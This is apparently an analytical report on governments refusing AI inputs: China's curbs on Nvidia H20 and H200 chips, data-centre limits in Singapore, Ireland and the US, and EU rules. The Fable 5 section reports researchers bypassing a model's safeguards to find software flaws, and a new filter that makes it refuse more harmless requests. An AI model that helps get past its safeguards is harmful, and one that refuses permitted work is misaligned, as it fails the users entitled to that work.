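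China has refused two chips that the United States decided to allow, the H20 and the H200. Both are made by Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI processors, and both are weaker than its most advanced products, which American export controls have kept out of China since 2022. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers to comply with American rules. The H200 is much more powerful, but a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China still cannot legally buy for its data centres.

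### From discouragement to a customs block

The United States restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and began licensing them in July. Within weeks, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging its use. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives, the notices discouraged it most strongly for government and national security work but did not ban it. In some notices, the authorities asked companies why they bought the H20 when domestic chips were available. In the same month, according to CRN Asia's *Does Beijing’s Nvidia ban signal a new phase in US-China tech standoff?*, the government required publicly owned data-centre companies to buy at least half of their chips from Chinese producers.

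In September the internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies, including TikTok's owner ByteDance and the online retailer Alibaba, to stop testing and buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Several companies had planned to order tens of thousands.

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. A month later Chinese officials told companies to pause their orders while the government worked out conditions. The Decoder's *China expected to approve Nvidia H200 imports this quarter after initial hesitation* (2026) reports that one option was to make every buyer of H200s also buy a set proportion of Chinese chips, and that officials were expected to allow commercial use but exclude the armed forces, government agencies, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure. But by mid-January, customs had reportedly told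 companies to halt all H200 imports, according to MLex's *China tightens tech supply chains with Nvidia H200 curbs, software ban* (2026).

The block loosened a little in the summer. In July an American official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 (Reuters, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). By November about 600,000 were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large shipments (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they might be allowed fewer than 200,000 in total for training models, but should favour Chinese chips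 for running them. Expected demand for 2026 was more than two million H200s, so that allowance would meet less than a tenth of it.

China does not appear to have published a ban on either chip. Its market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia in December 2024 and announced a preliminary finding of a violation in September 2025. Officials have also introduced energy-efficiency standards that the H20 does not meet. But journalists learned of the notices, the September instruction and the import limits mostly from unnamed people, and the ministries did not answer their questions. CRN Asia describes the data-centre quota as a mandate but cites no published order. Private instructions let Beijing tighten or relax the policy without changing a law. They also make it hard for other governments to tell how long the refusal will last.

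### What the chips can do

Training a model and running it (inference) make different demands on a chip. Training requires a great deal of arithmetic. According to Nvidia's published specifications, the H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second at a precision common in training, and the H20 performs about 148 trillion. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong can therefore do about as much arithmetic per second as four million H20s.

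For inference, the speed of a chip's memory often matters more, because the chip must reread the model's parameters for each new piece of text. The H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second and the H20 reads 4. If a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, the H200 can read them all about 69 times a second and the H20 about 57 times. A single user would notice little difference, although the H200 trains models nearly seven times faster.

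How well Chinese chips compare with American ones depends on the American chip. By September 2025 Chinese regulators had concluded that processors from Huawei, the country's leading AI chip company, and other domestic firms matched or surpassed the weakened Nvidia chips that China could buy. Trump also said that Huawei already had chips comparable to the H20, one of those weakened chips. Beijing was promoting domestic chips and Trump was defending the sale of American ones, so both had a reason to make these claims. The H200 is a much more powerful chip. AsiaOne reports that Chinese alternatives still cannot match some of its capabilities, which makes it useful for training, particularly with Nvidia's software.

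Huawei was also struggling to make enough advanced chips to meet demand in 2025. Biden administration officials, who considered restricting the H20 but did not, estimated that losing the chip would make running advanced models three to six times more expensive for Chinese companies. That forecast assumed a complete loss of the H20 at a time when domestic chips were weaker, so it is a better guide to the risk Beijing was accepting than to what Chinese companies now pay.

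More recent evidence comes from the unofficial market, where a seller in mainland China offered a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan at the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cautions that this was a quoted price and may not have led to a sale. It also reports that a university procurement that month listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. Eight cards at that price would cost about 3.5 million yuan, excluding the rest of the server, so some buyers may be paying much less than the highest quoted prices.

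Suppose servers make up 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre and their price triples. The total cost rises from 100 to 220, so a fixed budget buys about 45 per cent as much computing. A company that obtains licensed chips or uses Chinese ones would lose less. The refusal cannot explain the whole price rise, because demand for AI is growing fast and memory chips are scarce worldwide.

### Nvidia's sales and China's suppliers

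Nvidia lost most of a large market, but its total sales kept growing. *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*, a summary of the company's results for the quarter to October 2025, puts revenue from the H20 at about $50 million. That was less than 0.1 per cent of the $57 billion total in Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). A year later, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion. Its forecast of about $130 billion for the next quarter assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

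It is harder to say how much of Nvidia's loss each government caused. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, blames American restrictions for reducing the company's share of China's AI data-centre chip market from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. But its finance chief, Colette Kress, said large Chinese orders had "never materialized" because of both geopolitical issues and an increasingly competitive market, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). The effect of China's own policy is clearest with the H200, because Washington had licensed sales to ten Chinese companies but few of the chips entered China.

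Chinese companies still want Nvidia chips. By October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards, which Nvidia makes for powerful desktop computers, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). One source told Reuters that buyers might receive only 5 to 10 per cent of their orders. The orders may exaggerate demand, since customers who expect to receive a small fraction of an order have a reason to ask for more than they need. Even so, the companies would probably not have ordered millions of desktop cards if they were satisfied with domestic chips.

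The refusal appears to be helping Chinese suppliers. Shares in the chip designer Cambricon rose by 20 per cent, the exchange's daily limit, on news of the notices about the H20. In a July 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies, domestic products accounted for 30 per cent of spending on AI chips, and the executives expected this to rise to 46 per cent over the following year (Gao, 2026, *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers*).

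The survey measured intentions, and the companies in it mostly use AI rather than build leading models. Spending on foreign chips could also rise even if their share falls. If the domestic share rises from 30 to 46 per cent, the foreign share falls from 70 to 54 per cent, but spending on foreign chips would still increase if the total budget grew by more than about 30 per cent. Four in five of the executives said they were already spending more on infrastructure than planned, mostly because of AI.

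The Chinese government also plans to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centres over five years, and Chinese companies are to supply at least 80 per cent of the core technology. A guaranteed market of that size gives chipmakers more reason to build factories than a temporary shortage of Nvidia chips does.

### Smuggled chips and chips abroad

Some chips reach China anyway. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement of the smuggling. Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national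 security* (2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. The senators also examined Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore.

Huang testified about evasion of American rules, which is only indirect evidence that companies also evade Beijing's. AsiaOne's report is more relevant. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had entered China through intermediaries and indirect routes, though none gave a number. The high prices suggest that smugglers supply far less than companies want, since a plentiful supply would have brought prices down. Smuggling may still matter a great deal to an individual developer. The Decoder cites reports that DeepSeek smuggled Nvidia chips on a massive scale.

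A Chinese company can also use American chips without bringing them home. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers remotely use advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. China's own import licences may encourage this. The United States allowed the first licensed buyers up to 100,000 H200s each, but they had to keep most of their chips outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

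Suppose a company brings 10,000 of its 100,000 chips into China and installs the other 90,000 in Malaysia. The leakage rate is then 1, since every chip kept out of China is running abroad. The company still depends on foreign governments, because Malaysia or the United States might cut off its access. But factories, hospitals and government offices inside China would depend less on those chips, which may matter most to Beijing.

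### Slower now or faster later

The argument that refusal slows China down depends on Huawei already selling every chip it can make. If it does, turning away an H200 leaves China with less computing power, because Huawei cannot make an extra chip to replace it. Beijing's exceptions suggest that officials recognise this drawback, because they were willing to admit some H200s for training, where domestic chips are weakest. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND, quoted in the Bloomberg report of August 2025, thought that Beijing was using uncertainty about its rules to reserve enough of the market for Huawei's output while letting companies buy H20s to meet the remaining demand.

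The opposite view is that a protected market will make China stronger later. Manufacturers can invest without fearing that a better Nvidia chip will take their customers, and programmers who have to use Chinese chips write the software that makes those chips useful. China is also extending the policy to chipmaking equipment. According to The Decoder, companies building chip factories must show that at least half of their equipment comes from Chinese suppliers, and Beijing eventually wants all of it to be Chinese. Naura, the largest of those suppliers, increased its revenue by 30 per cent in the first half of 2025.

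A hypothetical example shows why both views can be right at different times. In it, China starts by importing 60 units of computing a year and producing 40, and its domestic output grows by 30 per cent a year. Restricting imports to 10 units initially halves its new computing, from 100 units a year to 50. The last two columns of the table assume that protection raises domestic growth to 60 or 40 per cent.

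| Year | Imports allowed | Restricted, 60% domestic growth | Restricted, 40% domestic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 112 | 74 | 66 |
| 3 | 128 | 112 | 88 |
| 4 | 148 | 174 | 120 |
| 5 | 174 | 272 | 164 |

With 60 per cent growth, China adds more computing each year from the fourth year, and has added more in total by the end of the fifth. With 40 per cent growth, the total does not catch up until the eighth year. The example ignores that old chips wear out, and assumes that domestic and foreign units are equally good, which favours the restriction. It also assumes that growth can continue, although Gao reports that a shortage of memory chips is likely to limit Chinese chipmakers.

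The value of the policy to China therefore depends on how long the AI race lasts. If the most important advances come within two or three years, the refusal leaves China with less computing power when it matters most. If the race lasts a decade, a larger and more secure supply of chips could justify the early loss.

In late 2026 the best Chinese models are only months behind the strongest public American ones. Scher and colleagues put the gap at about six months in 2025. There is no obvious sign that the chip refusal has widened the gap, or that import substitution has closed it. But a company has to install chips, train a model on them and test it before release, so many effects of a block imposed in January 2026 might not appear until 2027. Smuggled chips, chips based abroad and better training methods could also hide a loss. Comparisons of the best models also wouldn't show whether a developer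 has too few chips to offer a good model cheaply to everyone who wants to use it.

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, refusal can also reduce the risk of disaster at first and increase it later. In the earlier example, team A led team B by 0.2 and the chance of disaster was 75 per cent. If B stands for China and refusal first lowers its capability by 0.05, A's lead grows and the chance of disaster falls to about 69 per cent. If the new factories later leave B 0.05 above its original level, the chance rises to about 81 per cent.

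### What other countries lose

The world's dependence on a few chip companies gives governments a way to control AI. A country that can stop the supply of chips can limit how much AI another country builds, and one that knows where the chips are can check whether others are complying with an agreement. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues depends on tracing chips and keeping large groups of them in monitored facilities. If China makes its own chips, an American threat to withhold supplies would be much less effective, and Nvidia's sales records would no longer indicate how much computing power China has.

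Some chip features that could help verify an agreement also worry Beijing. Chinese officials feared that Nvidia's chips might reveal their location or contain a remote off switch, which Nvidia denied. In 2025 American officials were exploring whether location tracking could help stop smuggling, and members of Congress had proposed requiring it. To China, such tracking can look like a tool for surveillance or coercion. Europe's loss of access to American models in June 2026 made the fear of being cut off more credible, although it involved software rather than chips.

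Verification would still be possible if China had a separate chip supply chain. Inspectors could count chips as they leave Chinese factories and visit the data centres that use them. But they would need China's consent, whereas the United States can impose conditions on chips it exports without a treaty. Foreign suppliers of chipmaking equipment would keep some leverage for as long as Chinese factories needed their machines.

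American officials disagreed about this trade-off before China made its choice. Some wanted to keep Chinese developers reliant on weaker American chips so that Huawei would have fewer customers, and therefore less revenue and experience. Others objected that the sales would strengthen China's AI companies and add to the country's computing power. China's refusal gave the second group much of what it wanted in the short term, but it also hastened the growth of the independent Chinese chip industry that the first group feared.

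Independence from American chips could also affect the danger of war over Taiwan, which makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips. As long as Chinese developers rely on those chips, a war that stopped production would hurt them as well as their American competitors. If China had its own supply, the same war would harm American AI much more than Chinese AI. China would then have one less reason for restraint, though a decision to fight would also depend on many other things.

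### Refusing a component to stay in the race

China is refusing American AI chips to keep another country from limiting its AI development, whereas India's refusal of driverless cars limits what its own companies can do with AI. Beijing accepts more expensive computing for a time because a developer that relies on American chips can lose them whenever Washington changes its policy. Refusing the chips makes more sense as the risk of a cutoff grows, even though they are better and still on sale.

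The exceptions fit this aim. China was willing to allow in the H200 for training and told companies to prefer domestic chips for inference, where it could more easily do without American ones. A government trying to slow AI would have more reason to restrict training, which is how developers create more capable models. China has also kept paying for new data centres. The United States therefore has little reason to treat the refusal as a pause or to slow its own development in response.

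## Limits on data centres in Singapore and Ireland

Large data centres are easier to track than smuggled chips. They stand on known sites, cost hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and have a capacity that analysts can measure in megawatts (MW) of electricity. If a country turns data centres away and companies build them next door instead, capacity figures should show the shift. Singapore and Ireland both limited new data centres because of the strain on their resources. Singapore is the better test of displacement because it has a neighbour with room to build.

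### Singapore's pause and selective reopening

In 2019 Singapore's government told the industry that it would temporarily stop releasing state land for data centres and allowing new ones on state land already in use. *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), the Ministry of Trade and Industry's answer to a parliamentary question, explains that growth had become too fast. The government had approved 768 MW in the five years to early 2021, up from 307 MW in the previous five. It was worried about water and electricity, not AI. Existing centres kept running, and Singaporeans could still use any online service.

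The government finished its review by January 2022, when Singapore had more than 70 data centres totalling about 1,000 MW. It said it would welcome new data centres but be "more selective" (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Written reply to PQ on data centres*, 2022). Since then it has rationed capacity. Four operators received a combined 80 MW in July 2023. In August 2026, four of more than 20 applicants provisionally received 50 MW each (Singapore Economic Development Board, *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre*, 2026).

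Winners of Singapore's latest call for data centre applications must get at least half of their power from green sources such as low-carbon hydrogen. For every 100 units of electricity that reach the computers, a centre may use at most 25 more on cooling and other overheads, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's second data centre call for application*.

### Johor's growth

The Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore, had 10 MW of data centres at the start of 2021, according to w.media's *Johor*. By 2024 it had 397 MW in operation, according to AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), a study by a regional economic monitoring organisation. By mid-2026 it had 1,110 MW, almost as much as Singapore's 1,118 MW (Business Today's *Johor Propels Malaysia In Asia Pacific As The Region’s Largest Data Centre* (2026)).

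*Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne, describes Johor as the "overwhelming" beneficiary of Singapore's pause and puts the benefit at $35 billion. Business Today values Johor's entire data centre market at $39 billion, so the Reuters figure seems to imply that almost all of that market was displaced from Singapore, which is unlikely.

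AMRO treats Singapore's pause as one of several causes of Malaysia's data-centre growth. Malaysia has the lowest average electricity price of the five Southeast Asian economies AMRO compares, plenty of water, and tax allowances of up to 100 per cent of capital spending, and Johor has cheap land. AI also increased demand for computing everywhere, and American chip rules reportedly sent some Chinese demand to Malaysia (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*).

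The Klang Valley, the area around Kuala Lumpur, has hosted data centres since the 1990s and offers the same national tax breaks as Johor, but it had only 107 MW in 2024. Johor started with almost nothing and overtook it, so something particular to Johor must have mattered, most likely its closeness to Singapore's undersea cables, engineers and customers. But some companies would have built in Johor for its cheaper land and power even if Singapore had never paused new data centres.

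### A leakage rate for the pause

Estimating a leakage rate for the pause requires two assumptions, because neither the growth it caused abroad nor the reduction at home can be observed directly.

Singapore approved 768 MW of data centre capacity in five years, or about 154 MW a year. At that pace, a three-year pause prevented about 461 MW. Johor's capacity grew by 387 MW between the start of 2021 and 2024. If the pause caused all of that growth, the leakage rate, meaning the share of prevented capacity that moved to Johor, is 387/461, or 0.84. If it caused half, the rate is 0.42.

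Singapore's data centre capacity might also have grown faster without the pause, since approvals in one five-year period were 2.5 times those in the previous one. If approvals had grown by the same factor again, the pause would have prevented about 1,153 MW of new capacity.

| Share of Johor's growth caused by the pause | Leakage if Singapore lost 461 MW | Leakage if Singapore lost 1,153 MW |
|---|---|---|
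| All | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Half | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| A quarter | 0.21 | 0.08 |

These rates cover only Johor. Borneo Bulletin's *Singapore's data centre investment prospects dim, says report* describes a similar migration to Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore, and including it would raise the rates. The calculation also compares approvals in one country with working capacity in the other, although data centres take years to build.

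Counting planned capacity as working capacity would cause a much larger error. DC Byte (2024), a data centre research firm, put Johor's total at more than 1,500 MW in February 2024, but most of that was still under construction or only planned. Using that total in the first calculation would give a leakage rate above 3.

Johor's later growth is harder to attribute to Singapore. If Singapore had kept adding 154 MW a year after 2021, it would have had about 1,690 MW by mid-2026, roughly 570 MW more than it did. Johor had added 1,100 MW by then. Even if all 570 MW had gone to Johor instead, almost half of Johor's growth would need another explanation, and the obvious one is AI. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that one Johor campus had computing power equal to 34,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2024 and now has the equivalent of 584,000.

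### Ireland's grid connections

Ireland restricted new data centres without announcing a pause. In November 2021 its energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told grid operators to offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The operators had to consider whether the site was in an area short of power, which counted heavily against Dublin, where most Irish data centres are. The regulator said a moratorium would be inappropriate, but the law firm William Fry argues in *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* that the criteria were strict enough to amount to one.

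A new policy replaced that direction in December 2025. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) sets out the tests for data centres with a connection above 10 megavolt-amperes, roughly 10 MW. Location is still a factor, and the owner must provide generators on or near the site that can run on demand, as well as new renewable generation equal to at least 80 per cent of the centre's annual consumption. The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) reports that the generators must also supply homes and businesses.

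A data centre that draws 50 MW all year uses 438 gigawatt-hours, so to meet the renewable condition its owner would have to add about 350 gigawatt-hours of renewable supply a year. That would take a wind farm of about 130 MW, assuming that the turbines average 30 per cent of their maximum output. A rich technology company can afford this, so Ireland has in effect gone from refusing new data centres to making them expensive.

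Nobody appears to have published a count of where the refused Irish projects went. A company serving European customers can choose among many countries, so Ireland has no equivalent of Johor. A new centre in Spain or Norway might be a displaced Irish project or one that its owner always meant to build there. Ireland's leakage rate could therefore match or exceed Singapore's without anyone being able to tell.

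### Moratoria and blocked projects in 2026

Resistance to data centres grew quickly in 2026, above all in the United States, which leads the AI race. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports that in July New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on large new data centres, planned to last a year. *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide* (Zafar, 2026) reports that fourteen states had proposed similar bans by then, and that Maine's failed by one vote.

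Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, counts 603 local moratoria and other restrictions in 445 counties up to October, 534 of them adopted in 2026. In November, voters in both Republican and Democratic areas took the restrictive side on all 42 local ballot questions about data centres that he identified.

It is less certain that these restrictions stop construction. Miklian finds that builders had started 16 per cent of projects whose county adopted a restriction within six months of their announcement, against 47 per cent of other projects. But most projects in the first group were less than a year old. Once he allows for age and size, the gap shrinks to about 8 percentage points, and the margin of error includes zero. Some restrictions also exempt existing plans. Independence, Missouri, paused new applications but exempted a project already under review. Miklian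 could not track where developers went next, so he could not calculate a leakage rate.

Estimates of the value of the affected projects vary widely. The Economist put the value of blocked projects worldwide at almost $100 billion in June 2026, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site whose summary does not explain how the magazine reached the figure. Data Center Watch, a tracking group, counted 75 projects worth $130 billion in the United States alone in the first quarter of 2026, as much as in all of 2025 (Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*). The group's count includes delayed projects as well as blocked ones, which may explain the difference.

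*Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (The News International, 2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy STL Partners that public opposition has delayed or cancelled projects worth $77 billion in the United States and $42 billion in Europe. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports $64 billion of halted investment for the third quarter. Adding these estimates together would count many projects twice, and none of them excludes projects that developers later built elsewhere. The estimates measure disruption, and the world may have lost much less computing power than they suggest.

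### Local harms and the risks of models

When a data centre is built elsewhere, its demand for power and water moves there too. AMRO estimates that every 100 MW of capacity needs about 4.2 million litres of water a day, the amount 10,000 people use. At that rate, Johor's 1,110 MW of capacity would use the same amount of water as 111,000 people, in a state of about four million. Many operators use less, for instance by recycling wastewater or using closed-circuit cooling.

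Johor has also begun to limit data centres. It rejected about 30 per cent of applications between June and October 2024, and late in 2025 it banned two types of data centre that use extreme amounts of water. A property analyst told Reuters that interest in Thailand was already growing. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) notes that some of the harm could also return to Singapore, which buys water from Malaysia under an agreement that lasts until 2061.

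Moving a data centre can reduce environmental harm, depending on where it goes. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026), a modelling study, finds that placing new data centres around the world where energy is easier to get would cut their carbon emissions by 37.9 per cent. But moving capacity from Europe to North Africa would raise emissions by 16.8 million tonnes a year.

The risks from AI models depend much less on where the data centre is. A criminal who uses a model to write malicious software gets the same help whether it runs in Singapore or Johor, and a developer can train a dangerous system in either place. If Singapore rejects a data centre and it opens in Johor instead, Singapore saves the electricity, but its people are just as exposed to the risks from the models.

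### Which government controls the hardware

When something goes wrong at a data centre, the host country's government can send inspectors, demand records, cut off the electricity or seize the machines. A government that refuses a data centre gives up these powers over it. If Singapore wanted to check what a developer was training in Johor, it would have to ask Malaysia.

The United States supplies the chips, so it can restrict data centres in other countries through export licences. On 19 November 2026 it began to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It also extended its controls to remote access, so an exporter anywhere now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other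 countries (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, an H200 scores about 15,840, so the threshold is about 760 H200s, a tiny fraction of the largest Johor campus's capacity. Data centres that already provide more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports.

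Days later, Washington blacklisted the Singapore company Megaspeed and six related firms, three of them listed in Malaysia. One of the three, Speedmatrix, had reportedly run Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). Malaysia's trade ministry arranged for data centre operators to be told not to host or serve the seven firms.

The United States could threaten Malaysia's supply of new chips, but it needed Malaysia's help to control the machines already there. A Chinese source who had managed a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". If he is right, the American rule will have prevented far more computing capacity in the region than Singapore's pause did.

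### The effect on total computing power

Singapore's pause probably changed where companies built more than how much they built. If it prevented 461 MW in Singapore and 42% of that was built in Johor instead (a leakage rate of 0.42), the two places together ended up with about 270 MW less, little more than half of what the single Johor campus in Epoch AI's data now draws. The worldwide loss was probably smaller, because some projects went to Batam or further away. There is too little evidence to give a figure for Ireland.

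The supply of chips may matter more to advanced AI than any small country's planning rules. When chips are scarcer than places to put them, refusing a data centre frees its chips for another site, and the world's total computing power barely changes. If sites and electricity become scarcer than chips, each refusal will reduce that total by more, and limits across much of the United States could slow AI development in a way that limits in Singapore or Ireland could not. *Moving bits instead of watts* estimates that 10 to 15 per cent of the world's data centre capacity will still face connection delays in 2030, even if energy systems adapt.

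## Europe's strict rules and its loss of American models in June 2026

Ireland limited the data centres that AI runs in, while the European Union (EU) mostly regulates what companies may do with data and AI. The EU has not refused AI as a whole, but a developer that finds its rules too strict or too uncertain can decide not to sell there, leaving Europeans without a product that no government has banned. In June 2026, Europeans also lost access to two of the most capable American models for 19 days because the United States had ordered their developer, Anthropic, to cut off foreigners.

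### Investment after the data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Italy used to block ChatGPT, took effect across the EU in May 2018. It limits how companies may use personal data and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. It is several years older than the AI boom, so economists have had time to study its effect on investment.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, uses difference-in-differences to compare venture capital deals in the EU and the United States. In an early version with data up to September 2018, the number of EU deals per week fell by 17.6 per cent relative to American deals, and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6 per cent.

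This comparison exaggerates Europe's loss if investors moved their money to the United States. Suppose each side had 100 in investment before the law, and investors then moved 10 from Europe to America. Europe would have 90 and America 110, a gap of 20, although Europe lost only 10. Total investment would be unchanged, so the leakage rate would be 1. The study can therefore show that Europe became less attractive than America, but not how much investment the world lost.

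Four months is also a short time, and some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would enforce the law. European venture funding reached a record in 2021, but American funding did too, during a worldwide boom, so Europe's record doesn't show whether the law did lasting harm.

Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found a larger effect on apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), they followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and the number of new apps fell by half. Most apps attract few users, but developers cannot tell beforehand which will succeed, so halving the number of new apps also removes some that would have become popular. Using an economic model of the app market, they calculate that the law reduces the value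 users get from apps by about a third in the long run. The law's effect is hard to isolate because it reached developers around the world, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, and because Google tightened its own technical requirements in the year the law took effect.

Some of the law's effects faded quickly, while others lasted. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 per cent just after the law took effect, but were back at the old level by the end of 2018. Mert Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud company and found that two years after the law took effect, European firms stored 26 per cent less data than comparable American ones and did 15 per cent less processing. This is the most relevant result for AI, which needs both data and processing. The drop is not purely a loss, because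 the law was meant to make companies keep less personal data.

### Products that arrived late

Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July. Ireland's data protection regulator had complained that Google had not given it enough information about privacy.

Apple gave a different reason for holding back some AI features in Europe. In June 2024 it said that complying with the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to open their systems to rivals, could endanger users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, took this as an admission that the features would shut out competitors. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after American ones.

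In July 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook, said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. It still planned to offer them in Britain, whose data protection law is almost the same as the EU's. Meta's complaint was therefore more about how regulators would apply the law than about its wording.

The licence for those models gave companies based in the EU no right to build on them, but let Europeans use products that contained them. An American company could therefore add one of the models to its software and sell that software in Germany, while a German competitor could not. Europe was still exposed to any risks from using the models, but lost some of the development work.

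Companies have an interest in blaming delays on rules they want to weaken, and they often launch products in stages anyway. Still, the cases of Bard and Apple suggest that the usual effect on European customers was a delay of months. A delay that long can matter much more to a developer trying to build on the newest model.

### The AI Act's later deadlines

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, entered into force in August 2024 but applies in stages. Since February 2025 it has banned a few uses, including social scoring and, with some exceptions, software that infers the emotions of employees or pupils. These narrow bans are the clearest case of the EU refusing AI.

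Rules for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Developers must document their models and have a policy for respecting copyright. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses a "systemic risk", so its developer must also test it for serious dangers and report incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

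The most demanding rules cover "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The EU has postponed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It has also postponed the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, when the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were still unfinished.

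The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so nobody can measure their effect on investment. Investors may react in advance, as they seem to have done when Italy blocked ChatGPT, but they would be reacting to a law whose dates and details have already changed.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, the American government ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

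Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic objected that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. As a result, the model also refuses harmless requests more often.

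On 26 June the US government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls four days later, and access returned on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions Anthropic agreed to: look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls. OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

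Another state denied Europe the models. No European government had refused them, and several wanted them back. The episode still showed what it means to be without a frontier model, and how governments behave when they discover that they can be cut off. A government that refuses AI chooses when the refusal starts and which uses it covers, and can prepare, whereas European users had no warning in June.

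The episode is weak evidence of economic harm. Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models kept working. Most users had had Fable for three days and could go back to the models they had used the week before. A long cut-off from every American model would be different, and the events of June don't show how much harm it would do.

### Brussels, London and Ottawa

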